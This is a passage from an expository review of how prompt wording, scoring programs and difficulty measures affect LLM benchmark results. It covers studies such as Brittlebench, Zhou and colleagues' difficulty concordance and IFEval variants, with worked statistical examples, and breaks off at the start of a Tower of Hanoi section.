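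As with paraphrased instructions, the size of the gaps between models is the likely explanation. If two models average 4.90 and 4.88 out of 5 on 100 answers, a wording that makes the judge take one mark off three of the leader's answers reverses their order. If they average 8.1 and 7.3 out of 10, a wording that lowers every score by half a mark doesn't change the order. Strong models probably answer most of SQuAD v2's short questions correctly, which would leave only small gaps. Subasic and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also didn't rank the models repeatedly under the same wording, so some of the instability on SQuAD v2 may be noise unrelated to wording.

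The MT-Bench prompts are also not strict paraphrases. The original lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail as criteria. One alternative mentions coherence and informativeness, and another mentions accuracy and completeness. Some of the disagreement between individual scores therefore comes from different criteria rather than different wording. This makes the stable ranking on DailyDialog more convincing, because the same models scored higher even when the criteria changed.

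These results are compatible with *Flaw or Artifact?*. Hua and colleagues varied the prompts given to the models and kept the judge's prompt fixed, while Subasic and colleagues varied only the judge's prompt. A good judge can remove false differences between templates, but the wording of the judge's prompt can still decide which of two closely matched models wins. An evaluator who always uses the same judge prompt cannot detect the effect of its wording.

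### A gradient that came from the scoring

Scoring errors distort a difficulty gradient when r or f changes with difficulty. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy items and 50% of hard ones correctly. A matching rule accepts 98% of the correct easy answers but only 80% of the correct hard ones, which are longer and can take more forms. If the rule accepts no wrong answers, the observed scores are 88% and 40%, and the gap grows from 40 points to 48. Accepting too many wrong answers on hard items narrows the gap and can reverse the gradient.

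Jadhav and Danve found a reversed gradient in all four of the models they tested. Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, wrote 263 easy, medium and hard text tasks covering the 35 skills in the US Department of Labor's list. To avoid the biases of LLM judges, they scored the replies with a program that gave up to 3 points for completeness, 3 for depth, 2 for reasoning and 2 as a "Difficulty-Adjusted Bonus". The program looked at features such as length, structure and keywords, and did not check whether the replies were factually correct. Converted to a scale of 0 to 100, the scores were:

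| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 56.5 | 61.2 | 61.9 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 54.5 | 58.5 | 61.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.9 | 58.4 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.8 | 57.8 | 60.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 59.0 | 61.0 |

Jadhav and Danve think harder tasks scored higher because they led to longer and more structured replies, which earned more points, and not because the models were better at them. The bonus may also have contributed. It was worth up to 20 points on the 100-point scale, and they don't explain how the program awarded it. If harder tasks got a larger bonus, that could account for the whole 7.8-point rise.

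The four models come from four developers in three countries, and all scored higher at each step up in difficulty. This agreement is good evidence against explanations that apply to only one developer, such as an oddity in its training data, but not against causes common to all four models, such as the tasks, the difficulty labels or the scoring program. Ten more model families tested with the same program would probably have shown the same reversed gradient. A second scoring method that checks whether the replies are correct would be a much better test.

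The same problem affects results that Jadhav and Danve do accept. They suggest that the models have converged on similar skills, because the models' overall scores were between 56.4 and 60.0. But a scoring program that rewards length and structure could make different models look alike. The program also gave extra credit for calculations in mathematics tasks and for working code in programming tasks, and those two skills had the highest scores, at 73.2 and 71.8. No other skill scored above 61.7.

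## Brittlebench: separating question difficulty from wording effects

A model may get a question wrong because the task is too hard for it or because of how the question is worded. In *Brittlebench*, a Meta study with a revised version dated October 2026, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much each contributes. They altered the questions of well-known benchmarks in 15 ways and gave the versions to eight models. Wording matters to the extent that a model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others, while consistent differences between questions reflect the questions themselves.

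### Fifteen ways to alter a question

The alterations, or perturbations, belong to four groups:

- Word-level changes are typos, merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, random runs of spaces, and the deletion of common words such as "of" and "to".
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the beginning and end of the text.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
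- Paraphrasing rewrites the question with different vocabulary, with different sentence structure, or freely. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases.

Only the paraphrases resemble what another question writer might have written. The typos are far more frequent than in ordinary careless typing, because the default setting gives each word a 50% chance of getting one.

Romanou and colleagues count a question's meaning as preserved if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. For the four riskiest changes (typos, deleted words, merged words and split words), GPT-5 checked 2,400 altered questions and found five that failed this test. Splitting the phrase "greater than", for example, can change a question's logic. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94% of the time.

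Five failures are too few to explain drops of several points. But the experts judged only whether a reader could still answer the question, not whether it had become harder. People would probably make more mistakes on a heavily misspelled exam too, and the study has no human scores on the altered questions. Typos may therefore lower scores partly by making the questions harder.

### Splitting the variance

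Let Y be 1 when the model answers an item correctly in a given version and 0 when it doesn't. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of Y for each model on each benchmark into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

If pᵢ is the share of versions in which the model gets item i right, V_item is the variance of pᵢ across items. It is large when the model always gets some items right and always gets others wrong. V_prompt is the average of the variance within each item, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). An item that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to V_prompt, and one that it gets right half the time adds the most.

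Here is an invented example with four items in four versions:

| Item | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Paraphrase | pᵢ | pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model gives 9 correct answers out of 16, so its overall accuracy is 0.5625 and the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246. V_prompt is the average of the last column, 0.109. V_item is the variance of the four values of pᵢ, 0.137. The share of variance due to the prompt, which the paper calls brittleness, is 0.109 / 0.246 = 44%.

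Brittleness can be high even when the choice of wording doesn't affect the benchmark score, because V_prompt counts every flip, including flips that cancel out in the average. Suppose the model got item 2 right only in the original and quotation-mark versions, and item 3 only in the typo and paraphrase versions. Every version would then score 50%, but V_prompt would be 0.125 out of a total of 0.25, a brittleness of 50%.

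A difficulty measure such as human time or the number of steps gives every version of an item the same value, so it can't predict whether the model's result will flip between versions. At best, it can account for V_item.

### Which changes lowered the scores

The main experiment used six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. The table gives each model's accuracy on the clean questions and its loss, in percentage points, under the most harmful change in each group. The prompts for these results contained no worked examples.

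| Model | Clean accuracy, % | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
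| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score, and the two commercial models lost about as much as the open ones. Padding had little effect on the commercial models but greatly lowered the scores of several open ones. Seven of the eight models lost at most 1.18 points to paraphrasing, and all three kinds of paraphrase raised the scores of the two Llama-3.1 models. Romanou and colleagues note that GPT-4o's paraphrasing may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. But when the prompt included worked examples, Llama-3.1-70B lost up to 4.25 points to paraphrasing.

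Reporting the worst change in each group makes the effects look larger than they typically are. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.49 points to random runs of spaces, but its average loss over the six word-level changes was 3.2 points.

GPT-5's loss under paraphrasing is the exception, and it may not come from the paraphrasing. The model ran with minimal reasoning, and on the clean questions it scored below Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. It also lost between 3.5 and 5 points under changes as different as spaces around punctuation, merged words and an added persona. Something else that differed between the runs could explain these similar losses, but there's no way to check with only one run per version.

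The study's headline figure, a drop of about 21%, comes from padding the text with quotation marks for Llama-3.1-8B. In the version with worked examples, the same padding reduced this model's score to 10.67%. This is well below chance, so the scoring software probably couldn't extract an answer from many of the replies. Some of the drop from padding is therefore likely a scoring artefact.

On two further benchmarks, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B wrote out their answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.20% to 0.92% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.56% to 1.83%. The logic was often intact, but the models had copied the errors from the prompts into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", and a program with a broken variable name doesn't run.

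On GSM8K, padding reversed the ranking of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Qwen3-32B led by 65.05% to 53.75% on the clean questions but trailed by 20.47% to 49.23% on the padded ones. Qwen3-32B's clean score is suspiciously low, since the smaller Qwen3-8B reached 93.18% on this benchmark in Verma's measurements. The set-up may have been losing correct answers even without padding.

Asking Claude Opus 4.5 for a chain of thought helped only a little. Under three of the most harmful word-level changes, it lost an average of 2.38 points with a chain of thought and 2.79 without.

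Romanou and colleagues ran a smaller test on three models from other families to see whether the pattern extended beyond Llama and Qwen. Word-level changes lowered the scores of Gemma 3-4B, Mistral-8B and Phi-4-mini by between 2.79 and 5.97 points, and padding lowered them by between 7.97 and 17.74. The direction of these effects carried over between families much better than their size did.

### Rankings and the prompt's share of variance

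A single perturbation changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting even a swap between two neighbours. The size of the change varied by perturbation. Without worked examples, the average Spearman correlation with the original ranking ranged from 0.63 for line breaks to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. For comparison, the correlation would be 0.83 if every model in a ranking of six swapped places with a neighbour.

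Paraphrases barely lowered these models' scores on average, but they gave correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, hardly higher than the 0.82 for typos. As in the studies of paraphrased instructions, small shifts are enough to reorder models with similar scores. The study didn't rank the models twice on identical prompts, so some of the 63% may be ordinary variation between runs.

The prompt accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues describe these figures as upper bounds. If a model sometimes answers an identical prompt differently, a single run per version counts that change as an effect of the wording. The shares also depend on the perturbations, because heavier typos would cause more flips and raise V_prompt. They can be used to compare models tested on the same set, but they aren't fixed properties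 of a model.

MMLU and GPQA had the highest prompt shares of the benchmarks, both over half. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have become similarly good at these questions, so they now differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. Guessing is another possible explanation for GPQA. If a model guessed afresh on every version of every question, all items would have the same expected accuracy, and nearly all the variance would count as V_prompt. Many GPQA questions are too hard for small open models, so its high prompt share may partly reflect difficulty.

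The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It doesn't show whether their successors are less sensitive.

### A range around each score

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, an August study from IBM, report a much larger effect. They tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems from each of GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems. One language model wrote variations of each problem and another discarded those that changed the answer, which left about 20 per problem. For every score, the paper gives a worst case and a best case:

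- The worst case counts a problem as correct only if the model gets the original and every variation right.
- The best case counts it as correct if the model gets the original or any variation right.

The gap between the worst and best cases averaged 74.7 points. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems, 38.2% in the worst case and 99.2% in the best case.

No single rewording of the benchmark would produce either of those extremes. *Brittlebench* looks for the one change that lowers the score most across all the questions, whereas Thakur and colleagues look for the worst variation of each problem separately. A model can therefore have a wide range without being very sensitive to any particular wording. Suppose it has an independent 95% chance of answering each of 21 versions of a problem correctly. Its expected score is 95% whichever version the evaluator uses, but it would get all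 21 right on only about 34% of problems (0.95²¹). More variations would widen the range further.

The worst case matters to someone who needs a system to handle every reasonable phrasing of a request, which Phi-4 did for only 38.2% of the problems. Readers comparing benchmark scores should not treat that figure as a score Phi-4 could plausibly have received.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that wording sensitivity changes sign as models improve, because strong models lose more from rephrasing than they gain and weak ones often do the opposite. This pattern largely follows from the limits of the scoring scale, since a model that scores 95% can gain at most 5 points but lose up to 95, and one that scores 9% can lose at most 9.

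The results for individual kinds of rewording are more informative. Turning a problem into a series of smaller questions broke 48.9% of previously correct answers, compared with 11.7% for changing the whitespace. Mostly the same rewordings did the most harm across the eight models, which come from six developers, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. *State of What Art?* found that the same edit helped some models and hurt others, but its edits were often a single word. The IBM variations ranged from whitespace to a complete reorganisation of the problem, and rewordings that differ this much are easier to rank consistently across models.

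Faulty variations would also make models agree, because every model should fail a problem that no longer has an answer. In the paper's example of a question series, Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information to find the total thickness of four books. The paper prints only part of that variation, which asks for the thicknesses without giving any measurements. Phi-4's reply was correct if the full version also omitted them.

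No human checked the variations or the grading. When other models did the writing, checking and grading, the share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to between 34.0% and 36.2%. The ranking of the tested models by sensitivity barely changed (correlations of at least 0.98), so the comparison between models is more trustworthy than the size of the effect.

### Why other studies find that prompts matter little

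Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found that the choice of prompt explained only 2% of the variance they studied (95% interval: 0 to 58%). They had 16 language models rate the teaching in transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. Error was the squared difference between a rating and an estimate of how much the class had learned. Because the interval is so wide and this error measure differs from benchmark accuracy, the result is weak evidence that prompts don't matter.

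The 2% also covers only a prompt's average effect across all models, tasks and transcripts. A further 14% came from particular combinations of model, prompt and transcript. In *Brittlebench*, V_prompt includes both kinds of effect, because it counts a flip whether or not the same wording also hurts other items. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from this difference.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a similarly small share for MMLU. Prompt effects made up 2.7% of the variance, and accuracy under four wordings ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. But Messing decomposed the variance of the average score, not of individual answers. When a change in wording makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, the changes mostly cancel in the average, as in the invented example where every version scored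 50%. So a model can be highly brittle in the *Brittlebench* sense and still have a stable benchmark score.

The 2.7% also depends on Messing's exclusion of a fifth wording, which changed the required answer format by not telling the model to answer with a letter. Many replies to it ran into the length limit, and marking those as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. Deciding which wordings count as equivalent can therefore matter more than the statistical method.

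### How many wordings are enough

An evaluator wants the average score over all reasonable wordings and all similar items, but can test only V wordings on N items. Ignoring interactions between items and wordings, the standard error of the measured score is:

standard error = √(σ_w² / V + σ_i² / N)

Here σ_w is the standard deviation of scores between wordings, and σ_i is the standard deviation between items. Messing uses a fuller version with terms for interactions, temperature, judge models and repeated runs, and treats a change of scaffold as another change of wording.

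Suppose wordings differ with a standard deviation of 3 points, or 0.03, and items with a standard deviation of 0.45, about right for a model that answers 72% of them correctly. Then:

| Wordings | Items | Wording term | Item term | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.000900 | 0.000203 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.000900 | 0.000020 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.000090 | 0.000203 | 1.7 |

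With one wording, testing ten times as many items barely reduces the error. Using the same 10,000 replies to test ten wordings on 1,000 items nearly halves it. The usual standard error, which covers only the items, would be 1.4 points in the first row and 0.45 in the second. It would make the larger benchmark look three times as precise, although its actual precision is hardly better.

Messing found this problem when LLM judges scored pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. With 2,000 comparisons, ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one judge prompt contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time. They contained it more often with 100 comparisons, because adding data narrowed the intervals around a result specific to that judge and prompt.

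Testing ten wordings doesn't have to take ten times as many queries. If the evaluator divides 1,000 items evenly among ten wordings and asks each item once, the formula still gives 1.7 points. However, each wording's own score then rests on only 100 items, which is too few to find the best or worst wording.

Whether to add items or wordings depends largely on σ_w. Messing's four MMLU wordings suggest a value of about 0.6 points. One wording and 1,000 items would then give a standard error of 1.5 points, hardly more than the 1.4 from items alone, so the evaluator should add items first. In simulations on a pool of 200 MMLU questions, Messing's method added questions first, then new wordings once the questions ran out. At larger budgets, its error was about half that of asking every question in one wording. Asking each question three times in the same wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error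 of Messing's method.

The formula applies to one model's score. When two models answer the same items in the same wordings, any shift that affects both scores equally does not change the difference between them.

Because scores vary with wording, developers can also raise a score by choosing the wording after seeing the results. If a developer tries ten wordings whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and reports the best, the expected gain over the average is about 4.6 points, with no improvement in the model.

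Since evaluators rarely know σ_w in advance, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, propose estimating the required number of wordings from a cheaper model:

1. The evaluator runs a reference model on a large number of prompt variations (they used 100) and treats the result as the true average.
2. For each smaller number n, the evaluator draws many random sets of n variations and records how far their averages are from the true one.
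3. The evaluator picks the smallest n that meets the chosen standard. Lior and colleagues suggest being within 1 point with a probability of at least 90%.

They apply the same standard to the variance between wordings. For the average alone, a normal approximation gives a rough estimate of n, the number of wordings needed. With a standard deviation of 3 points, n is (1.645 × 3 / 1)² ≈ 25, and with 0.6 points, one wording is enough. In their tests, the number needed varied with both the model and the benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B needed more wordings than Llama-3.3-70B, so the small model's number was also enough for the large one. That may not hold for models from different families.

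An average over wordings doesn't show how badly a model does under an unlucky one. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the whole distribution of scores over a large set of templates. It tests a small, balanced sample of template-item pairs and predicts the remaining answers. In its simplest form, it predicts the chance of a correct answer by applying the logistic function to θ − β, where θ is how favourable the template is and β is how difficult the item is. Each reply gives information about both its template's θ and its item's β, so the method doesn't need to test every combination. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the distribution over 100 templates with about as much testing as two templates would need.

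Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on all 100 templates. Overall MMLU scores changed little, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. Within individual subjects, the gap between the best and worst templates was typically around 10 points. If scores are normally distributed across the 100 templates, that gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. An evaluator who reports results by subject therefore needs more templates than one who reports only the total.

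PromptEval needs fewer evaluations because it assumes that a template changes the log-odds of success by the same amount on every item. This assumption can work well for overall scores even when it is wrong for individual items, as Sadrieh's results suggest it often is. But it rules out a change in slope, so PromptEval's predictions can't show whether a rewording makes a difficulty gradient steeper. To find that out, an evaluator has to test several wordings on both easy and hard items.

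## Fifteen wordings across levels of human difficulty in three model families

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, gave 32 models from three families the same items, from easy to hard, each in 15 wordings. Ten were GPT models from OpenAI, ten were LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve were BLOOM models from the open research project BigScience. The models date from 2020 to 2023, and none were trained to reason at length before answering, as some later models are.

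Some of these were base models, trained only to continue text. Others were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow requests. Three pairs of LLaMA models and six pairs of BLOOM models differed only in this further training, so comparing the models within each pair can separate its effect from that of size.

The wordings came from textbooks, exams, scientific literature and the internet, or imitated those sources. A program sorted about 4.2 million replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where avoidant covered refusals, evasions and text that wasn't an answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could write up to 1,000 tokens, while the other models had limits of 72 to 384 on four of the five benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues chose limits that would fit the answer about 99% of the time, but a longer limit also leaves room to work through the problem, which may have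 helped the two GPT models.

### Difficulty as people expect it

| Benchmark | Items | Difficulty measure | Example, with its difficulty from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120: 35 |
| Anagram | 1,570 | Number of letters | "ngiotuq": 50 |
| Locality | 2,341 | How little known the city is | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto: 92 |
| Science | 1,544 | Human ratings of the question | What light does in a diamond: 37 |
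| Transforms | 730 | Length of input and output, plus the number of edits between them | Finding the domain in an email address: 39 |

For every benchmark except science, Zhou and colleagues compared several countable properties of the items and kept the one that best matched how hard people expected the items to be. They then fitted a logistic curve to convert that property into the percentage of people expected to fail. The sum in the table needs one carry, and people expected about 35% of the population to get it wrong.

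This conversion preserves the order of items within each benchmark, so the rank correlation between difficulty and success is the same for the number of carries as for calibrated difficulty. It does change the spacing between items, and therefore the slope of the gradient. The scale is also based on people's expectations, which may differ from how often they would fail. Most participants were non-experts, and nearly everything on some benchmarks looked hard to them. If a question about Toronto rates 92, even the easiest locality questions were probably not easy.

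### Falling success and failures on easy items

Zhou and colleagues sorted each benchmark's items into 30 groups of equal size by difficulty and averaged each group's results over the 15 wordings. Success fell as difficulty rose, and the correlations were high for every family and benchmark except BLOOM on addition. BLOOM may be an exception because a model that gets few sums right at any difficulty can't do much worse on the harder ones.

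The direction of the gradient carried over between families, but accuracy levels differed. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest group of any benchmark, after a correction for guessing on the science questions, while GPT-4 was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear improvement on easy ones, which flattens the gradient in both percentage points and log-odds.

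The gradient in science may come mostly from the gap between the benchmark's two sources, which are 1,000 basic questions from OpenBookQA and 544 graduate-level ones from GPQA. A model that does well on the first set and badly on the second will show a strong gradient whether or not human ratings predict anything within either set. NIST later found that the writers' difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond had almost no relation to difficulty for 22 models.

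### What difficulty concordance measures

A model can be unreliable on easy items even when difficulty and failure are highly correlated. If success falls steadily from 80% on the easiest items to 20% on the hardest, the rank correlation between difficulty and failure rate is a perfect 1, but the model still fails one in five of the easiest items.

Zhou and colleagues wanted a measure of something stricter, which they call difficulty concordance. A perfectly concordant model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it, so a user who knows that level knows when to trust the model. The measure builds on work by Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. Let ψ(h) be the success rate at difficulty h. Then:

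Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

spread S = √(2M − Ψ²)

concordance = 100 / (1 + S)

Ψ is the area under the success curve. M gives more weight to successes on harder items. For a given area, M is smallest when all the successes are at the easy end, and in that case 2M equals Ψ² and the spread is zero. Success on hard items combined with failure on easy ones increases the spread. (Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call 1/S "generality", and Zhou and colleagues convert it to a scale of 0 to 100, which gives the last formula.)

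Here are some invented curves, with difficulty running from 0 to 1:

| Success rate as difficulty rises | Average | Spread | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% up to 0.5, then 0% | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| Falls steadily from 100% to 0% | 50% | 0.29 | 78 |
| Falls steadily from 80% to 20% | 50% | 0.39 | 72 |
| 50% throughout | 50% | 0.50 | 67 |
| 5% throughout | 5% | 0.22 | 82 |

The second and third curves both have a rank correlation of −1. The first has the best possible concordance but a weaker correlation, about −0.87 with 30 groups, because success is tied within each half.

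Concordance was lower for the instruction-tuned models than for the base models, although the tuned models were right more often. Zhou and colleagues conclude that neither scaling nor tuning has produced a range of easy questions where users can rely on the models. The failures on easy items support that conclusion directly. The drop in concordance is weaker evidence, because a model can get a high value by failing nearly everything, as the last row of the table shows. Base models often failed, so part of the drop may come from the formula. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define a normalised version that gives every flat curve a value of 0, which would compare models with very different accuracy more fairly.

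The values also depend on the units of difficulty. If difficulty ran from 0 to 100, the values for the first four curves would be 100, 3.3, 2.5 and 2.0. Concordance figures are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same difficulty scale.

### Sensitivity to wording at each difficulty

Zhou and colleagues define prompting stability as the average of two probabilities, rescaled from the range 0.5–1 to 0–100. The first is the probability that, after a randomly chosen correct answer, the model is still right when the wording for that item is redrawn at random from all 15. The second is the probability that, after a randomly chosen wrong answer, the model is still wrong when the wording is redrawn in the same way.

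Stability simplifies to V_item divided by the total variance, which is 100% minus the brittleness in *Brittlebench*. The invented four-item example has a brittleness of 44%, so its stability is 56%.

Instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to prompt wording than base models. The difference was large in the GPT family, where GPT-3 davinci was highly sensitive and the later tuned models much less so, and smaller in the LLaMA family. Even on addition, which leaves little room for misunderstanding, the performance of the base GPT models and the LLaMA models depended heavily on wording.

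Zhou and colleagues found that a question's difficulty for humans made little difference to how sensitive models were to its wording. Some base models could solve easy items only under carefully chosen wordings, and the tuned models still had pockets of variability at various levels. *DOVE*, by contrast, found questions that a model always answered correctly and others that it always got wrong, which suggests that wording matters most in the middle of the difficulty scale. The results probably differ because *DOVE* grouped questions by the models' own answers, whereas Zhou and colleagues grouped them by how hard people expected them to be. Each of these human difficulty levels includes items that a model finds borderline, and rewording can change its answers to those.

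With some wordings, success didn't fall steadily with difficulty, and the models made fewer errors on hard items than with the average wording. Zhou and colleagues warn that a user may choose a wording because it works on hard questions and get more wrong answers on easy ones as a result. An evaluator could make the same mistake by choosing a template based on a sample of hard items and then using it for the whole benchmark.

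### What one wording and one family would have shown

A smaller study would usually have found that success fell with difficulty, since this happened almost everywhere, but its other conclusions would have depended on the model and wording used. With GPT-3 davinci and an unlucky wording, it would have reported that the model couldn't do easy tasks that it could do under another wording. With one of the unusual wordings, it might have concluded that human difficulty was a poor predictor of failure. A study of BLOOM on addition would have rejected carries as a difficulty measure, though they worked well for GPT and LLaMA. A study of only GPT models would have overestimated how much instruction tuning stabilises models in general.

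*Measured or Real?* (2026) reports how much a single prompt configuration reveals about which items are hard for a model. The study ran 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy, a science test, under 32 configurations. Reliability here is the share of the differences between items that would appear again under other configurations. With one configuration it was at most 0.65 for every model. Averaged over all 32, it was at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance. By the standard formula for averaging k repeated measurements with reliability g,

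reliability = k·g / (1 + (k − 1)·g)

fifteen wordings would raise a reliability of 0.65 to 0.97.

A difficulty gradient can still be reliable when results on single items are not. Each of Zhou and colleagues' groups contained about 100 addition problems, enough for effects that differ from item to item to mostly cancel out. But if a wording does better on hard items and worse on easy ones, that effect won't cancel out however many items the evaluator uses.

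Wording effects distort comparisons of individual items between families more. Suppose exactly the same items are hard for two models, but the evaluator measures difficulty for each model with one wording, at a reliability of 0.65, and the wording affects the two models in unrelated ways. The correlation between the measured difficulties would be only 0.65, and a reader might mistake the shortfall for a real difference between families.

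### Criticism and newer models

Four academics commented on the paper in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Andreas Kaltenbrunner objected that anagrams, additions and city distances are unusually hard for language models and that few people use the models for them. He and Pablo Haya Coll noted that the study did not include OpenAI's o1, which writes a chain of thought before it answers. Haya Coll manually tested o1-preview on prompts from the paper and saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed.

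In a separate document, Zhou and colleagues gave examples of failures by o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a large LLaMA-3.1 model. For instance, o1-preview unscrambled a 19-letter anagram to find "electroluminescence", but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The document also includes cases where a model answered correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. Both sides may well be right. The examples prove that these failures still occurred, but they don't show how often, because Zhou and colleagues selected them. Haya Coll's informal test doesn't give a rate either.

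In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 GPT, Llama and Qwen models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks were used to discard those that changed the meaning. Human reviewers agreed that 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs asked exactly the same thing. Average accuracy typically changed by less than 5 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wordings and by majority vote across the versions, but the two results differed on 23% of questions.

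Faghih and colleagues found that larger models were steadier, but some of that follows from their higher accuracy. On GSM8K, the original answer and the majority answer differed in correctness for 17.7% of questions with Qwen3-0.6B and 4.1% with Qwen3-32B, a ratio of 4.3. The models' accuracies were 62.7% and 94.2%, so the variance of a right-or-wrong result, p(1 − p) where p is accuracy, is also 4.3 times as large for the smaller model. The larger model was therefore no steadier relative to that variance.

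Their results also show why it helps to count avoidance separately. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen3-1.7B answered about 1% correctly, but its original and majority results differed on 21.8% of questions. Nearly all of those differences must have been between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer, which accuracy alone would not have registered.

### Passing ten variants at once

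Newer models can also look stable because a benchmark has become too easy. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ext

ends IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. It adds nine variants of each prompt, and a model passes a case only if it meets the requirements in all ten versions. Under this rule, GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4%, and Qwen3-0.6B's fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

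Only three of the nine variants are rephrasings. Three add an instruction, and three change the requirement or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450". When the test included only the original and the three rephrasings, GPT-5 passed 90.4% of cases. Wording alone lowered its score by at most 5.5 points, because some failures may be due to chance.

Dong and colleagues estimated the role of chance by running the original prompt ten times with random sampling. Llama-3.3-70B passed one run in 92.1% of cases, all ten runs in 85.6%, and all ten variants in 71.0%. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 87.6%, 71.0% and 58.8%. Repetition alone was enough to produce more than half of Qwen3-8B's drop between one run and the ten variants, though the comparison is rough because the variants ran without random sampling.

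The models differed substantially on word-count requirements. GPT-5 met these on 96.0% of single prompts and in all ten versions of 88.0% of cases. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 83.1% and 40.0%. If failures were randomly distributed across prompts, GPT-5 would have met the requirements in all ten versions of 66% of cases (0.96¹⁰), and Qwen3-32B in 16% (0.831¹⁰). Both models did much better than that, so their failures were concentrated in certain cases.

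Requiring success on all ten versions of a prompt also makes the gradient between easy and hard requirements look steeper. Averaged over six models, success on adding a title fell from 99.1% to 96.0%, while success on writing entirely in capital letters fell from 79.7% to 38.7%. The gap between the two grew from 19 to 57 percentage points. In log-odds, it grew only from 3.3 to 3.6, so most of the apparent steepening comes from the percentage scale. The stricter requirement also changed the order of models. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th of 26 open models on the original prompts but 7th under this requirement.

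## Tower of Hanoi: difficulty under different output instructions

Zhou and colleagues based their difficulty levels on what people expected to find hard. Puzzles allow a more exact scale, because an evaluator can enlarge them one piece at a time. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, used four such puzzles to test reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. It reported that these models almost never succeed once a puzzle passes a certain size. Much of the dispute that followed was about the prompt's instruction to write out every move.

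### The puzzles and the prompt

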